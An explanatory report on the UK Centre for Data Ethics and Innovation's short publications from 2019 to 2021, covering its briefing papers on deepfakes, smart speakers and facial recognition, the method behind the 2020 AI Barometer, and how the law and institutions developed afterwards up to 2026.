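# Short reports of the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation under Ollie Buckley, 2019 to 2021

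## The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation under Ollie Buckley

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was the UK government's advisory body on data and artificial intelligence (AI). The government announced it in the 2017 Autumn Budget, set it up in 2018 and ran it, under two names, until January 2025. Ollie Buckley, a civil servant, was its founding executive director. In its first years the centre published short briefing papers on single technologies, called snapshots, and the AI Barometer, which ranked AI risks and opportunities in five sectors. It also published a log of new uses of data and AI against COVID-19, with a survey of public opinion on such uses. The CDEI had no power to enforce its advice, so these papers had an effect only if readers chose to act on them.

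### Origin and remit

In June 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) asked the public how the new body should work. In its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), DCMS argued that Britain already had a strong network of regulators, and that any new formal powers should probably go to them. The centre would point out gaps in the rules and leave others to fill them. DCMS also promised to seek a statutory footing for the centre "as soon as possible", meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it and secure its independence.

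More than a hundred organisations and individuals replied, and most welcomed the idea. According to the government's response, DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), some businesses thought the plan focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics worried that a body with close links to industry might struggle to challenge unethical practice. DCMS told the centre to treat ethics and innovation as mutually supporting aims and to watch for conflicts of interest, leaving the board to manage the tension between the two aims.

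The final terms of reference, published in November 2018, gave the centre three jobs: to look ahead for risks and opportunities, to work out with others what good practice looked like, and to tell the government where it needed to act. Most of the short reports come from the first job, which included reviewing the rules for gaps, finding out what citizens thought, and "horizon-scanning", or looking out for new technologies and the problems they may bring. For this job, the June draft used the words "barriers" and "opportunities", and "risks" appeared only in the November text. The CDEI's *AI Barometer* (2020) follows the later wording closely, and its foreword opens by citing the instruction to scan for opportunities and risks. DCMS also dropped the draft's line about setting high-level ethical principles.

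Roger Taylor, who also had a role at the exams regulator Ofqual, chaired the board. Its members included Edwina Dunn from the data industry, the fertility doctor Robert Winston, the Bishop of Oxford and two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute. Pending legislation, the centre was an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair had to agree each year's work with the Secretary of State.

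At a Science and Technology Committee hearing in February 2019, transcribed in *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019), the Labour MP Darren Jones asked Taylor what powers the centre would have if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. "None," Taylor replied, apart from the power to say that it had happened. Taylor supported a statutory footing but did not think it would make "the blindest bit of difference" to how the board behaved. Until the centre had one, he said, the board's independence depended on the conduct of its members. Without a statutory footing, nothing in law would stop a later minister from changing the centre's purpose.

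At the same hearing, Taylor explained why the centre planned shorter work alongside its two large reviews. He wanted some staff free to look quickly at matters of public concern, such as facial recognition. He also described a first high-level report on where the risks and opportunities lay across the economy. He warned that there were so many useful things to do that the centre might attempt too many and achieve little.

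The CDEI grew from 3 staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021, according to its own review of its first two years, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). Its annual budget rose from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22. By July 2021 it had published 12 reports and 38 blog posts. It was still small for a body whose remit ran from policing to energy supply. Taylor had told MPs at the outset that covering the whole range of issues would take more money than the government had budgeted.

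### Buckley and his speech of July 2019

Buckley worked as a strategy consultant before joining the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit in the Cabinet Office in 2010. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Oliver Buckley*, he then worked almost entirely in data policy. At the Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees the government's online services, he was a deputy director in the data group and worked on open data and on what he and his colleagues called a new social contract between citizen and state on data. He came to the CDEI from DCMS, where he was deputy director for the Digital Charter and data ethics. The Digital Charter was the government's programme for agreeing norms for the online world, and the CDEI was a core part of it. He now works as a consultant on AI and technology policy.

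On 2 July 2019 Buckley spoke in the City of London at the launch of a report on AI in financial services. According to Global Government Forum's *UK data ethics chief warns of threat to public trust* (2019), he said the centre was developing an "AI barometer" to assess the opportunities and risks of AI across the economy. It was also working on "hot topic issues", including facial recognition and the role of AI in insurance.

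He then put two problems to the finance professionals in the room. The first was that banks can now identify vulnerable customers from their transactions, such as people whose online spending shows a gambling addiction. He asked whether a bank should step in to protect them, or whether looking is already a gross intrusion on their privacy. The second was that better prediction lets insurers charge low-risk customers less, but can also raise the price for others so high that they cannot buy cover. Buckley asked whether that was acceptable, and in what circumstances. As reported, he left both questions open. The examples are well chosen because the difficulty remains even when the technology works as intended.

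Buckley's main claim was that the UK would get the full benefit of AI only if the public trusted it. People who suspected that the technology was working against them, he argued, would be a problem for everyone who wanted to use it. He also saw a commercial opportunity. He credited the City's success in large part to good regulation and thought the UK could do the same for AI by writing rules that other countries would take as their standard. He made a similar case about the police in Policing Insight's *Artificial Intelligence in policing*. In the City speech, at least as reported, he assumed that trust was necessary and offered no evidence for it. The centre's own polling on trust came later.

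### Who wrote the reports

Buckley ran the centre's office. Taylor worked only two or three days a week as chair, so the daily running of the staff must have fallen largely to Buckley as executive director. Little of the centre's output is credited to him individually, and the reports were published in the institution's name. DCMS had planned from the start for staff to report directly to the board, and the CDEI said when it released the first three snapshots that the board had chosen their subjects. The idea for the Barometer also predated Buckley's speech, since Taylor had described such a report to MPs five months earlier.

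The individual names that do appear are not Buckley's. Taylor signed the Barometer's foreword, and its acknowledgements list the outside experts and organisations that took part, but no staff. A conference biography, AI Summit London's *Michael Birtwisle* (the title misspells his surname), describes the CDEI adviser Michael Birtwistle as a lead author of the first Barometer. Benedict Dellot, a CDEI colleague, wrote a blog post looking back on the insurance snapshot, *Reflecting on the CDEI's Snapshot on AI & Personal Insurance* (2020), which suggests that he worked on that paper but does not prove it. In the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, looked back on the centre's work and thanked Taylor and the board. Buckley led the organisation that produced these papers, but the evidence does not establish that he wrote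 them.

The exact date of his departure is uncertain. He still held the post on 9 February 2021, when Civil Service World's *DCMS upgrades Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation role* (2021) reported that the department was advertising it at a higher grade, on an 18-month contract. City AM's *Government's data ethics centre poaches CBI digital director as new lead* named Felicity Burch of the Confederation of British Industry as his successor, due to start in August. She was in the job by 10 September, when techUK, the technology trade association, welcomed the centre's new advisory board. It is therefore unclear whether he was still in charge when the last of the COVID-19 publications came out in March 2021.

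### What the centre published

The shorter publications came out in this order:

- **12 September 2019:** three snapshots, on deepfakes and audio-visual disinformation, on AI in personal insurance, and on voice assistants such as smart speakers.
- **28 May 2020:** a further snapshot, the CDEI's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020).
- **18 June 2020:** the AI Barometer, which the CDEI (2020) introduced on its blog that day.
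- **July 2020:** a report on data sharing in the public sector and how far the public trusts it.
- **During 2020:** the COVID-19 repository, a log of new uses of data and AI in the pandemic, to which the CDEI (2020) added in monthly releases.
- **Early February 2021:** a review of how local councils had used data during the pandemic.
- **March 2021:** an analysis of six months of repository entries, together with the survey of public attitudes.

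The snapshots, the Barometer and the repository differ from the CDEI's two long reviews, on online targeting (February 2020) and on bias in algorithmic decision-making (November 2020), because the government commissioned the reviews and expected formal recommendations from them. It had promised to reply to those recommendations within six months.

The short reports vary widely in length. A snapshot takes 15 to 20 minutes to read, by the centre's own estimate, while the Barometer runs to about 150 pages. In its 2019 work programme, the CDEI listed facial recognition among the snapshots due from late August of that year, but the paper appeared nine months later. The long reviews were also late. The centre had promised its recommendations on targeting for December 2019 and those on bias for March 2020.

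### After 2021

In its two-year review of July 2021, the CDEI set three priorities for the following year: trying out new ways for organisations to share data, helping public bodies use data and AI responsibly, and laying the foundations for an AI assurance industry. AI assurance means checks that let outsiders judge whether a system is safe, fair and lawful, much as an auditor checks a company's accounts. The priorities did not include scanning for risks and opportunities. The centre had already been moving towards practical projects with partners such as Police Scotland and the Ministry of Defence, and the review made this its main work.

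Taylor left at the same time. In *Reflections from Roger Taylor*, Taylor (2021) wrote that much good work had been done, but that the UK had lost ground on its ambition to lead the world's debate about managing AI. He still agreed with the CDEI's founding idea that each sector's regulator should deal with AI in its own field, with help from a central expert body. But general AI laws and new AI regulators were gaining support, with the European Union in front, and he thought Britain had done too little to show that its alternative worked.

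Ministers then settled the question of independence that MPs had raised in 2019. On 10 September 2021 the minister for media and data, John Whittingdale (2021), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, told Parliament that the centre's primary role would now be to put the government's own data and AI policy into practice. He therefore saw no need for a statutory footing "at this time", and the centre would no longer have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS. In 2018 the department had called a statutory footing critical to the centre's independence and authority. From this point the CDEI mostly carried out ministers' policy, so it could manage without the distance from them that an adviser needs to tell them they are wrong.

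The centre lost the rest of its outward independence in stages. Its advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, according to a notice on the CDEI's *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2022). On 6 February 2024 the centre, by then a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from its name. The unit (2024) said the new name reflected its mission more accurately. The minister Ian Murray later told an MP that its remit had stayed the same, though its functions had evolved since 2018, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

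In January 2025 DSIT split up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, as described in the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Work on the public sector's use of AI moved to the Government Digital Service, where Buckley had once worked. AI assurance moved to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the team that studied public attitudes joined the department's digital inclusion staff. The unit also announced that the Government Digital Service would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The data policy specialist Jeni Tennison now chairs the panel, according to *About me*.

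DSIT itself lasted another 18 months. In July 2026 the government abolished it and divided its functions among other departments, as set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Government Digital Service moved to an enlarged DCMS, the department that had created the CDEI. Digital inclusion went there too, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, presumably with the public attitudes team. AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, where Darren Jones had argued in 2019 that the CDEI should have been from the start. The government's announcement did not assign AI assurance to a department, although it was the one of the three 2021 priorities that was meant to grow into an industry.

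## Briefing papers on deepfakes, smart speakers and facial recognition

The snapshots were the centre's simplest publications to make. Staff collected no data of their own, but read academic work, white papers and policy documents, interviewed experts and wrote up what they had learned for readers new to the topic. Dellot explained in February 2020 that the CDEI wanted to separate fact from fiction because too much reporting on AI was "driven more by rumour than evidence", which left policymakers unsure of the real risks and the public unable to hold them to account. The deepfakes paper, for example, ends with six common myths and a correction for each.

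A paper made this way depends on whom the CDEI talks to. The CDEI named seven experts for the deepfakes paper, three of them from Google and none from a group that supports victims of online sexual abuse. It named six for the paper on smart speakers and 30 for the one on facial recognition. The 30 included police officers, regulators, a company that sells the technology to shops, and the civil liberties groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch.

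The CDEI's third paper of September 2019, *AI and Personal Insurance*, discussed the pricing problem that Buckley had raised with the City that summer. The CDEI added that AI could let insurers cover people they had wrongly thought too risky, but that insurers might also use data that customers did not know they had given away. It urged insurers to agree with the public on what was acceptable, and meanwhile to write clearer privacy notices, check their data for discrimination and keep a register of outside data suppliers.

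The insurance industry welcomed the paper. The head of the Chartered Insurance Institute, a professional body, called it a step in the right direction, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Chartered Insurance Institute seeks public's view on ethical issues in data gathering*. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Insurers advised to build trust over use of AI* found its guidance useful and practical. Five months after publication, Dellot reported that insurers increasingly wanted ground rules, but did not name any that an insurer had adopted because of the paper.

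### Deepfakes

The CDEI's *Deepfakes and Audiovisual Disinformation* (2019) defined deepfakes as images or sound manipulated with advanced software to change how a person, object or setting appears. The name comes from a Reddit user who began posting doctored pornographic videos in 2017, typically with celebrities' faces in place of the performers'. The CDEI distinguished four types:

- **Face replacement**, or face swapping, puts one person's face onto another person in a picture or video.
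- **Face re-enactment**, or puppetry, keeps a person's own face but changes its movements, so that they seem to say something they never said.
- **Face generation** produces pictures of people who do not exist. Developers train two neural networks against each other, one to make faces and the other to judge whether they look real.
- **Speech synthesis** builds a model of a voice that can read out any text.

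Face swapping was the best-known form of deepfake, and the CDEI explained it with the help of the developer Alan Zucconi. For example, someone might have a video of Ben and want to put Anna's face on him.

1. **Extraction.** They collect footage of both people, cut it into single frames and crop each frame to the face. It helps if Anna and Ben have similar heads.
2. **Training.** They train two autoencoders, one on Anna's face and one on Ben's. An autoencoder is a neural network in two parts: an encoder compresses the picture into a short numerical summary, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. The two networks share one encoder but have separate decoders. The shared encoder therefore learns to record what any face has, such as an expression and an angle, while each decoder learns to draw one particular person.
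3. **Swapping the decoders.** They run a frame of Ben through the shared encoder and then through Anna's decoder. Out comes Anna's face with Ben's expression.
4. **Insertion.** They fit the new face back into every frame of the video at the right angle. Zucconi considered this the hardest part, because it relies on hand-written code and errors creep in easily.

The CDEI describes the third step backwards. In its version, the source's picture (Anna's) goes to the target's decoder (Ben's), which would produce Ben's face with Anna's expression, the opposite of the result it goes on to describe. The mistake does not affect the policy advice, but it is awkward in a paper written to teach beginners.

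The CDEI was calm about the danger deepfakes posed to politics. Good fakes still took specialist skill and software that few people had, and the CDEI had yet to see a convincing deepfake of a politician that could distort public debate. The nearest case was a Belgian party's 2018 spoof, in which a fake Donald Trump urged Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. Some viewers believed it, and the party had to explain that it was fake. The CDEI also warned that once any video might be fake, guilty people could dismiss real footage of themselves.

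The CDEI was more worried about harm that was already happening. The Dutch company Deeptrace had counted about 8,000 deepfake pornographic videos on adult websites. Many were probably crude and fooled few viewers, but they still distressed the people in them. Shallowfakes, which need only basic editing, also worked well. Someone had slowed down a clip of the American politician Nancy Pelosi (whom the CDEI wrongly called a senator) to make her sound drunk, and the altered clip had spread widely.

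The CDEI doubted that new laws would achieve much alone, since the makers of deepfakes are hard to identify and often live abroad, and a broad ban could also apply to film-makers and satirists. It still wanted platforms to have a legal duty to deal with harmful content, and the law on sexual images to be updated. It saw detection and education as complements to legislation. Detection could mean looking for unnatural blinking or flickering skin, or having the camera attach a record of origin to a video during filming. The CDEI admitted that forgers might adapt to each new test, and that nobody knew whether lessons in spotting fakes changed what people believed.

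The judgement about politicians was fair for 2019, but convincing political fakes had appeared by the 2024 general election. In the weeks before the vote, one fake video appeared to show Labour's Wes Streeting insulting his colleague Diane Abbott, and another the Labour candidate Luke Akehurst mocking his constituents. Smart Thinking, a website on think-tank research, described both while introducing a paper from the Centre for Policy Studies, which found such fakes easier and cheaper to make than ever. Both men still won their seats, Streeting by only 528 votes. The government relied on existing law. In Hansard's *Deepfakes* (2024), the minister Viscount Camrose told the Lords that false statements of fact about a candidate's character were already an election offence.

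The CDEI was right to put sexual deepfakes first, and if anything it underrated them. It noted that the makers of DeepNude, an app that made crude images of women undressed, had withdrawn it. Two years later, a website that did the same thing received 38 million hits in eight months. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, cited this figure in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022). According to techUK, the number of deepfake videos of all kinds online grew by 550% between 2019 and 2023.

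Parliament has since gone much further than the CDEI suggested. Sharing an altered intimate image was still not an offence in July 2022, as Allen (2022) noted in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*. The Law Commission recommended making it one, and the government agreed. The Online Safety Act 2023 created the offence and also put duties on platforms, much as the CDEI had hoped. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced guidance for police on new offences aimed at "nudification" tools. Targeting suppliers partly answers the CDEI's objection that makers are hard to find, because a company that sells a tool has to be visible to its customers, although one based abroad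 may still be out of reach.

The Ministry of Justice had already requested the review of intimate images when the CDEI published its snapshot, which mentions the review but did not prompt it. The Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent* dates the request to 2019 and the final report to July 2022.

The paper's caution drew no objection from three websites that discussed it. The day after publication, UnHerd (2019), a comment website, praised the paper as "cool-headed" and welcomed its doubts about legislation. Information Literacy's *Deepfakes explained* (2019), a post on a blog about finding and judging information, recommended it as a useful overview. The European Science-Media Hub, which the European Parliament runs for journalists, repeated the paper's view that law would not be enough without screening tools and digital literacy.

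### Smart speakers

At least one in five British homes had a smart speaker by 2019, according to the CDEI's *Smart Speakers and Voice Assistants* (2019). The paper dealt mainly with Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant, Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. It began with the common belief that smart speakers record everything in the house and send it to the manufacturer.

Smart speakers listen all the time but do not normally send what they hear. The speaker holds the last few seconds of sound in a temporary store and scans it for a "wake-word" such as "Alexa". When it detects the word, it starts streaming audio to the company's servers. Software there turns the speech into text, identifies the request and chooses a response, such as playing a song or running a search. The servers send the spoken answer back to the device.

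Smart speakers sometimes detect their wake-word when nobody has said it, and then send a piece of private conversation to the company. Users had found such recordings stored in their accounts. People might also hear them. In April 2019 Amazon admitted that staff reviewed a sample of recordings to improve the system, and in July, after a batch of Dutch recordings leaked, Google confirmed that its contractors did the same. Google and Apple then suspended the practice in Europe. The CDEI thought mistaken recordings would become rarer as the technology improved, but was more critical of the companies' reluctance to explain what they did with the data.

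Profiling was a more speculative worry. A person's voice can reveal mood, tiredness and perhaps illness, and Amazon had patented a version of Alexa that could detect that a user was ill and offer to sell them medicine. The CDEI pointed out that a patent does not prove a company is building what it describes. As far as the CDEI knew, no commercial assistant yet analysed emotion in people's recordings.

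The smart speaker paper's last concern was access to information. A screen shows a list of results, while a speaker usually reads out one, so whoever picks that answer has great influence over what people buy and believe. Half of users said they got news from their speaker, yet fewer than a quarter could remember which organisation had produced their daily bulletin. The CDEI nevertheless defended the NHS for letting Alexa read out its health pages, because the arrangement involved no patient data, was open to other companies and gave people a reliable source.

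The CDEI asked companies to explain plainly, perhaps through the speaker itself, what they collected and who might listen to it. It wanted users to have real control over their recordings, including what outside developers received, and more processing on the device so that less speech left the home. It said regulators should gather evidence as the market grew, and users should ask their assistants what happened to their data and change the settings or the device if the answer did not satisfy them. The advice to users is weak because it relies on a company's own product to give a candid account of the company.

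In March 2025, Amazon moved away from the advice on local processing by withdrawing a setting that let some Echo speakers handle requests without sending recordings to its servers. It has also rebuilt Alexa on large language models, so open-ended conversation, which the CDEI considered beyond voice assistants in 2019, is now an ordinary feature.

techUK's *CDEI publishes snapshot papers on ethical issues in AI* (2019) summarised this paper with the other two, and Information Literacy pointed its readers to it.

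### Facial recognition

The facial recognition snapshot came out in May 2020, when the Metropolitan Police had just moved from trials of the technology to regular use. The software finds a face in an image, crops out the background and turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features and their relative positions. In verification, the software compares this template with one stored template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or an airport gate checks a passport. In identification, it compares the template with every one in a database, as when a police camera checks passers-by against a watchlist of wanted people. The CDEI concluded that identification was the riskier use, especially when done live and in public.

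The comparison produces a similarity score, and the organisation using the software decides how high the score must be to count as a match. Lowering this threshold identifies more of the right people but also produces more false matches. Facebook could tolerate those errors when suggesting names in photographs, but a bank would want a high threshold, even though it would sometimes lock out real customers.

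A single accuracy figure can mislead. If 99% of people in a crowd are not on the watchlist, a system that never matches anyone is 99% accurate but misses everyone who is on it. The CDEI asked for two figures instead, the share of people on the watchlist the system misses and the share of other people it wrongly flags.

When few of the people scanned are on a watchlist, a facial recognition system that rarely flags the wrong person can still raise more false alerts than correct ones. In an invented example, cameras scan 10,000 faces, 5 of which belong to people on a watchlist. The system recognises 80% of those 5, so it raises 4 correct alerts. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,995 people, so about 10 of the 14 alerts the police receive are false. If 50 people in the crowd were on the watchlist, the same system would raise 40 correct alerts and about 10 false ones.

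The Metropolitan Police had set its facial recognition system to flag fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by wrongly. An independent review of its trials counted 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 of these and lost 4 people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, of whom only 8 were the right person. South Wales Police had 96 matches in 2019 and rejected 56. It stopped 27 people, and 23 of those were correctly identified. The difference suggests that careful human checking can prevent many wrongful stops, although the two forces had different watchlists and crowds. The figures do not include wanted people whom the systems missed.

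The CDEI listed three benefits of facial recognition: security, speed, and checks on a scale that human staff could not manage. Its evidence for speed was thin. The CDEI multiplied an American airline's claimed saving of nine minutes per boarding by Heathrow's 1,300 daily flights to get a possible saving of 195 hours a day, but about half of those flights are arrivals, which involve no boarding at Heathrow.

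According to the facial recognition paper, live cameras scan everyone who passes, usually without consent, although the police systems kept data only on people they matched. The best algorithms had become 20 times better between 2014 and 2018, but most systems still performed worse on Black and Asian people and on women. Cameras at demonstrations might put people off protesting. Private firms were building shared watchlists of suspected shoplifters with no agreed rules on whom to include. In a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 29% of people were uncomfortable with police use and 67% with use in schools. Experts ranked risks of this kind for the AI Barometer a few weeks later.

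The CDEI maintained that facial recognition was regulated, although no single law governed it. Data protection law covered every user. Police also had to follow the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and a code on surveillance cameras, with separate rules for covert use. Several regulators shared oversight, and people were confused about which regulator was responsible for what. The Biometrics Commissioner dealt only with DNA and fingerprints, while the Surveillance Camera Commissioner had no official role in promoting good practice among private firms. The CDEI did not say whether police use needed a new law. In the meantime, it asked forces to be open about where they put cameras, how they chose people for watchlists and who approved each operation. It also supported calls for common minimum safeguards.

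### The Bridges case and the law since

The CDEI relied heavily on one case in its account of the law. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by Liberty, had sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds he was in, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. In 2019 the High Court ruled for the police and found the legal framework clear and sufficient. The CDEI noted that an appeal was due in June.

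On 11 August 2020, eleven weeks after the snapshot came out, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, which also made its data protection assessment defective. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not ban the technology, and it rejected Bridges's argument that the force's use of it had been disproportionate.

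The ruling overturned the legal conclusion in the snapshot's summary but supported much of its advice. The CDEI had asked police to be more open about several things, including watchlists and locations. The snapshot reported the High Court's view that the police had no reason to expect discrimination, but did not connect this to its own explanation that most systems worked less well on women and on Black and Asian people.

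The next big test concerned the live facial recognition policy that the Met adopted in September 2024. The system had mistaken Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on a watchlist, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), but the High Court ruled against them in April 2026. The judges rejected the argument that officers still had too much discretion and found the policy compatible with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly, as Local Government Lawyer reported. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Starkey's *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial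 use of facial recognition* (2026).

The government has nevertheless decided that the existing rules are not good enough. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, called them a "vast patchwork" and promised a specific law, independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force using the technology. Police would follow one legal code and private firms, such as shops, another. The paper also reported 173 arrests from a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon and a 10.5% fall in crime there. There was no comparison area, so the cameras may not have caused the fall. The full consultation response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), extended the plan to other public bodies and to similar technologies.

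These are still plans. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed them on 17 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would define necessary and proportionate use and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The Police Reform Bill, which is due to contain the new rules, had not yet reached Parliament. On 25 November MPs opened an inquiry into police technology, and the Home Affairs Committee's *Technology in Policing* (2026) mentions concern about bias in facial recognition. For now, police work under much the same general laws that the CDEI described in 2020, as the courts have since interpreted them.

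The 2026 plans address several of the questions the CDEI raised, on a new law, clearer oversight and rules for private firms. But Liberty, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Information Commissioner were pressing for change before the snapshot appeared, and the Home Office did not mention it in its announcement. No outside review of the snapshot is known. The CDEI promoted it on its blog as a guide for "the dazed and confused", and promised to look next at private use, where it thought oversight was weakest.

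## The 2020 AI Barometer and how experts ranked risks

For the snapshots, CDEI staff decided which problems mattered most after reading and conducting interviews. For the AI Barometer of June 2020, they asked panels of outside experts instead, and combined the answers statistically to rank the risks in each of five sectors: criminal justice, financial services, health and social care, digital and social media, and energy and utilities. The CDEI called the method experimental and described it in unusual detail, so readers can check its strengths and weaknesses.

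### How the panels worked

The CDEI picked sectors that differed in how much personal data they used, how digital they already were and whether public bodies or private firms ran them. For each panel, it invited about 25 to 30 specialists from government, regulators, technology developers, companies in the sector, universities and civil society. Facebook, Barclays, the Metropolitan Police and Liberty took part. The report puts the total at over 100 experts, while the accompanying web page, the CDEI's *AI Barometer 2020* (2020), gives over 120.

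Staff drew up the lists from policy papers, academic work and interviews. They typically found about 25 risks and 10 opportunities per sector, and summarised each risk in a sentence or two. One criminal justice risk was the "gaming" of algorithms, such as altering the input data to lower an offender's risk score. When a risk arose in several sectors, staff kept the wording nearly the same. They left out general, deliberate breaches of data protection law, but included breaches that might result from unclear guidance.

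Each panellist then completed two online surveys that presented risks in pairs. In one survey, panellists chose the risk more likely to occur in the next three years, and in the other, the risk that would do more harm. The CDEI reasoned that people are better at comparing two things than at rating one. If two risks seemed equally likely, perhaps because both were already happening, panellists were to choose the one whose effects would come sooner. The likelihood scores therefore partly measure how soon panellists expected a harm.

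About 17 to 20 people per sector responded, according to the report's text, though its charts give 18 to 22. They made over 4,700 judgements, or roughly 470 per survey. That exceeds both the 300 possible pairs in a list of 25 items and the 250 judgements such a list would need under the common guideline of ten comparisons per item (Jones and Davies, 2023, *Comparative judgement in education research*).

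The last step was a half-day workshop for each sector, with 20 to 30 people, most of whom had done the surveys. They challenged the results, discussed three of the highest-ranked risks, voted on the opportunities and reviewed how well regulation was working. Staff then did further research to check the participants' claims.

### From choices to scores

The CDEI ran its surveys on No More Marking, a platform that schools use to compare pupils' writing. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, confirm that the platform uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams that have not all played each other. The model gives every item a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often judges will choose one item over the other. If risk A has the score a and risk B has the score b, then:

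P(A chosen over B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Here e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, judges choose A half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if it is one point ahead and 88% of the time if it is two points ahead.

The software calculates the scores from the choices. It looks for scores that make each item's expected number of wins match its actual number, so an item that was compared with stronger items gets a higher score for the same number of wins. An item that won every comparison would need an infinite score, so the software makes a small correction. In an example from the course notes *Comparative Judgement Practical*, an item that won all 24 of its comparisons is counted as having won 23.7.

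Raw scores typically run from about −5 to +5, according to No More Marking's *Moving beyond grades*. Because negative marks are awkward to explain to parents, the platform also offers scaled scores, and users can set their average and spread, according to No More Marking's *Understanding candidate feedback*. The Barometer's scores ran from 0 to 100. The risk that panellists most consistently considered the less likely of a pair got a likelihood score of 0. It could still be quite likely, and a risk with a score of 100 was not certain to happen.

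Readers also cannot compare scores between sectors, because no panel weighed an energy risk against a policing risk. *Howzat?* (2024), a study that used the same platform to rank hints for novice programmers, had the same limitation. Each judge saw hints for only one problem, so the study could not show whether the hints for one problem were better overall than those for another. A chart in the Barometer marks common risks as higher, medium or lower in each sector, but a "higher" mark for cyberattacks in two sectors does not mean that they are equally dangerous in both.

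The CDEI reported an average reliability of 0.77 across the ten surveys, ranging from 0.66 to 0.84, and considered 0.7 good and 0.8 excellent. It did not give a formula, but the usual figure for this kind of survey is the share of the variation in scores that is not due to random error. If the CDEI used it, about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences in how the panels saw the risks. Jones and Davies warn that this figure can overstate reliability. They prefer to split the judges randomly into two groups, score the items separately and check whether the results match. The CDEI did not report such a test. Reliability measures agreement, so a survey would look very reliable even if all its panellists shared the same mistaken belief.

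### The trouble with multiplying

To find the top five risks in each sector, the CDEI multiplied likelihood by impact. This is normal in risk assessment and makes sense when zero really means zero. A 10% chance of losing £100 costs £10 on average, and a loss that cannot happen costs nothing. The Barometer's zero only marks the lowest item on a list, and moving it can change which risk comes first. Two risks with invented scores show how:

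| | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Product with 50 added to every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 90 | 20 | 1,800 | 140 × 70 = 9,800 |
| Risk B | 45 | 45 | 2,025 | 95 × 95 = 9,025 |

Risk B ranks above Risk A at first, but adding 50 to every score puts Risk A above Risk B. The experts' opinions have not changed, since the gaps between scores are the same.

Something similar could happen in a real survey if staff added one far-fetched risk to the list. That risk would score zero, and all the other scores would rise. In *Howzat?*, a single very poor hint raised the scores of the rest in this way, and the researchers switched to plain rankings. Adding likelihood and impact would have been safer than multiplying them. With addition, Risk A leads by 110 to 90 before the change and by 210 to 190 after it. The order would still depend on how far each scale was stretched.

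How much this affected the Barometer is unclear, because its charts show the risks as dots without printing the scores. The top-five lists are the most likely to be affected. The CDEI also sorted the risks into four groups by higher or lower likelihood and higher or lower impact, which requires no multiplication. It said the risks that were high on both "need mitigating most urgently".

Panellists complained that the questions were vague. "Impact" could mean harm to one person, to a company or to the whole economy. "Likelihood" was easy to confuse with frequency. It was unclear, for example, whether a harm certain to occur in 1% of cases was more likely than one with a 2% chance of occurring in half of them. Panellists suggested that the CDEI check in future whether people's answers were consistent with each other.

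### Criminal justice

The criminal justice panel compared 26 risks and placed ten in the most urgent group. Five of the ten concerned facial recognition: loss of privacy in public places, keeping data for too long, bias, inaccuracy, and police use without public agreement. The others were bias in other algorithms, such as those that predict reoffending; decisions that nobody can explain; people not knowing that an algorithm was involved; unclear rules on sharing data with private firms; and growing demands for people involved in a case to hand over personal data.

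The strongest evidence concerned those demands for data, which were often made of victims. Inspectors had found that requests for victims' data were disproportionate in 39% of cases, and that examining phones forensically could take 11 months. A rape victim might have to choose between handing over years of private messages and having the case dropped.

Facial recognition is prominent partly because of how staff wrote the list. It had five entries, all of which reached the top group of ten. With a single entry, it could have filled only one of those places. Staff listed bias in facial recognition separately from bias in other tools, yet they combined technical complexity and commercial secrecy, which are different reasons why a decision might be hard to explain. The CDEI admitted that deciding what to combine was "an imperfect process".

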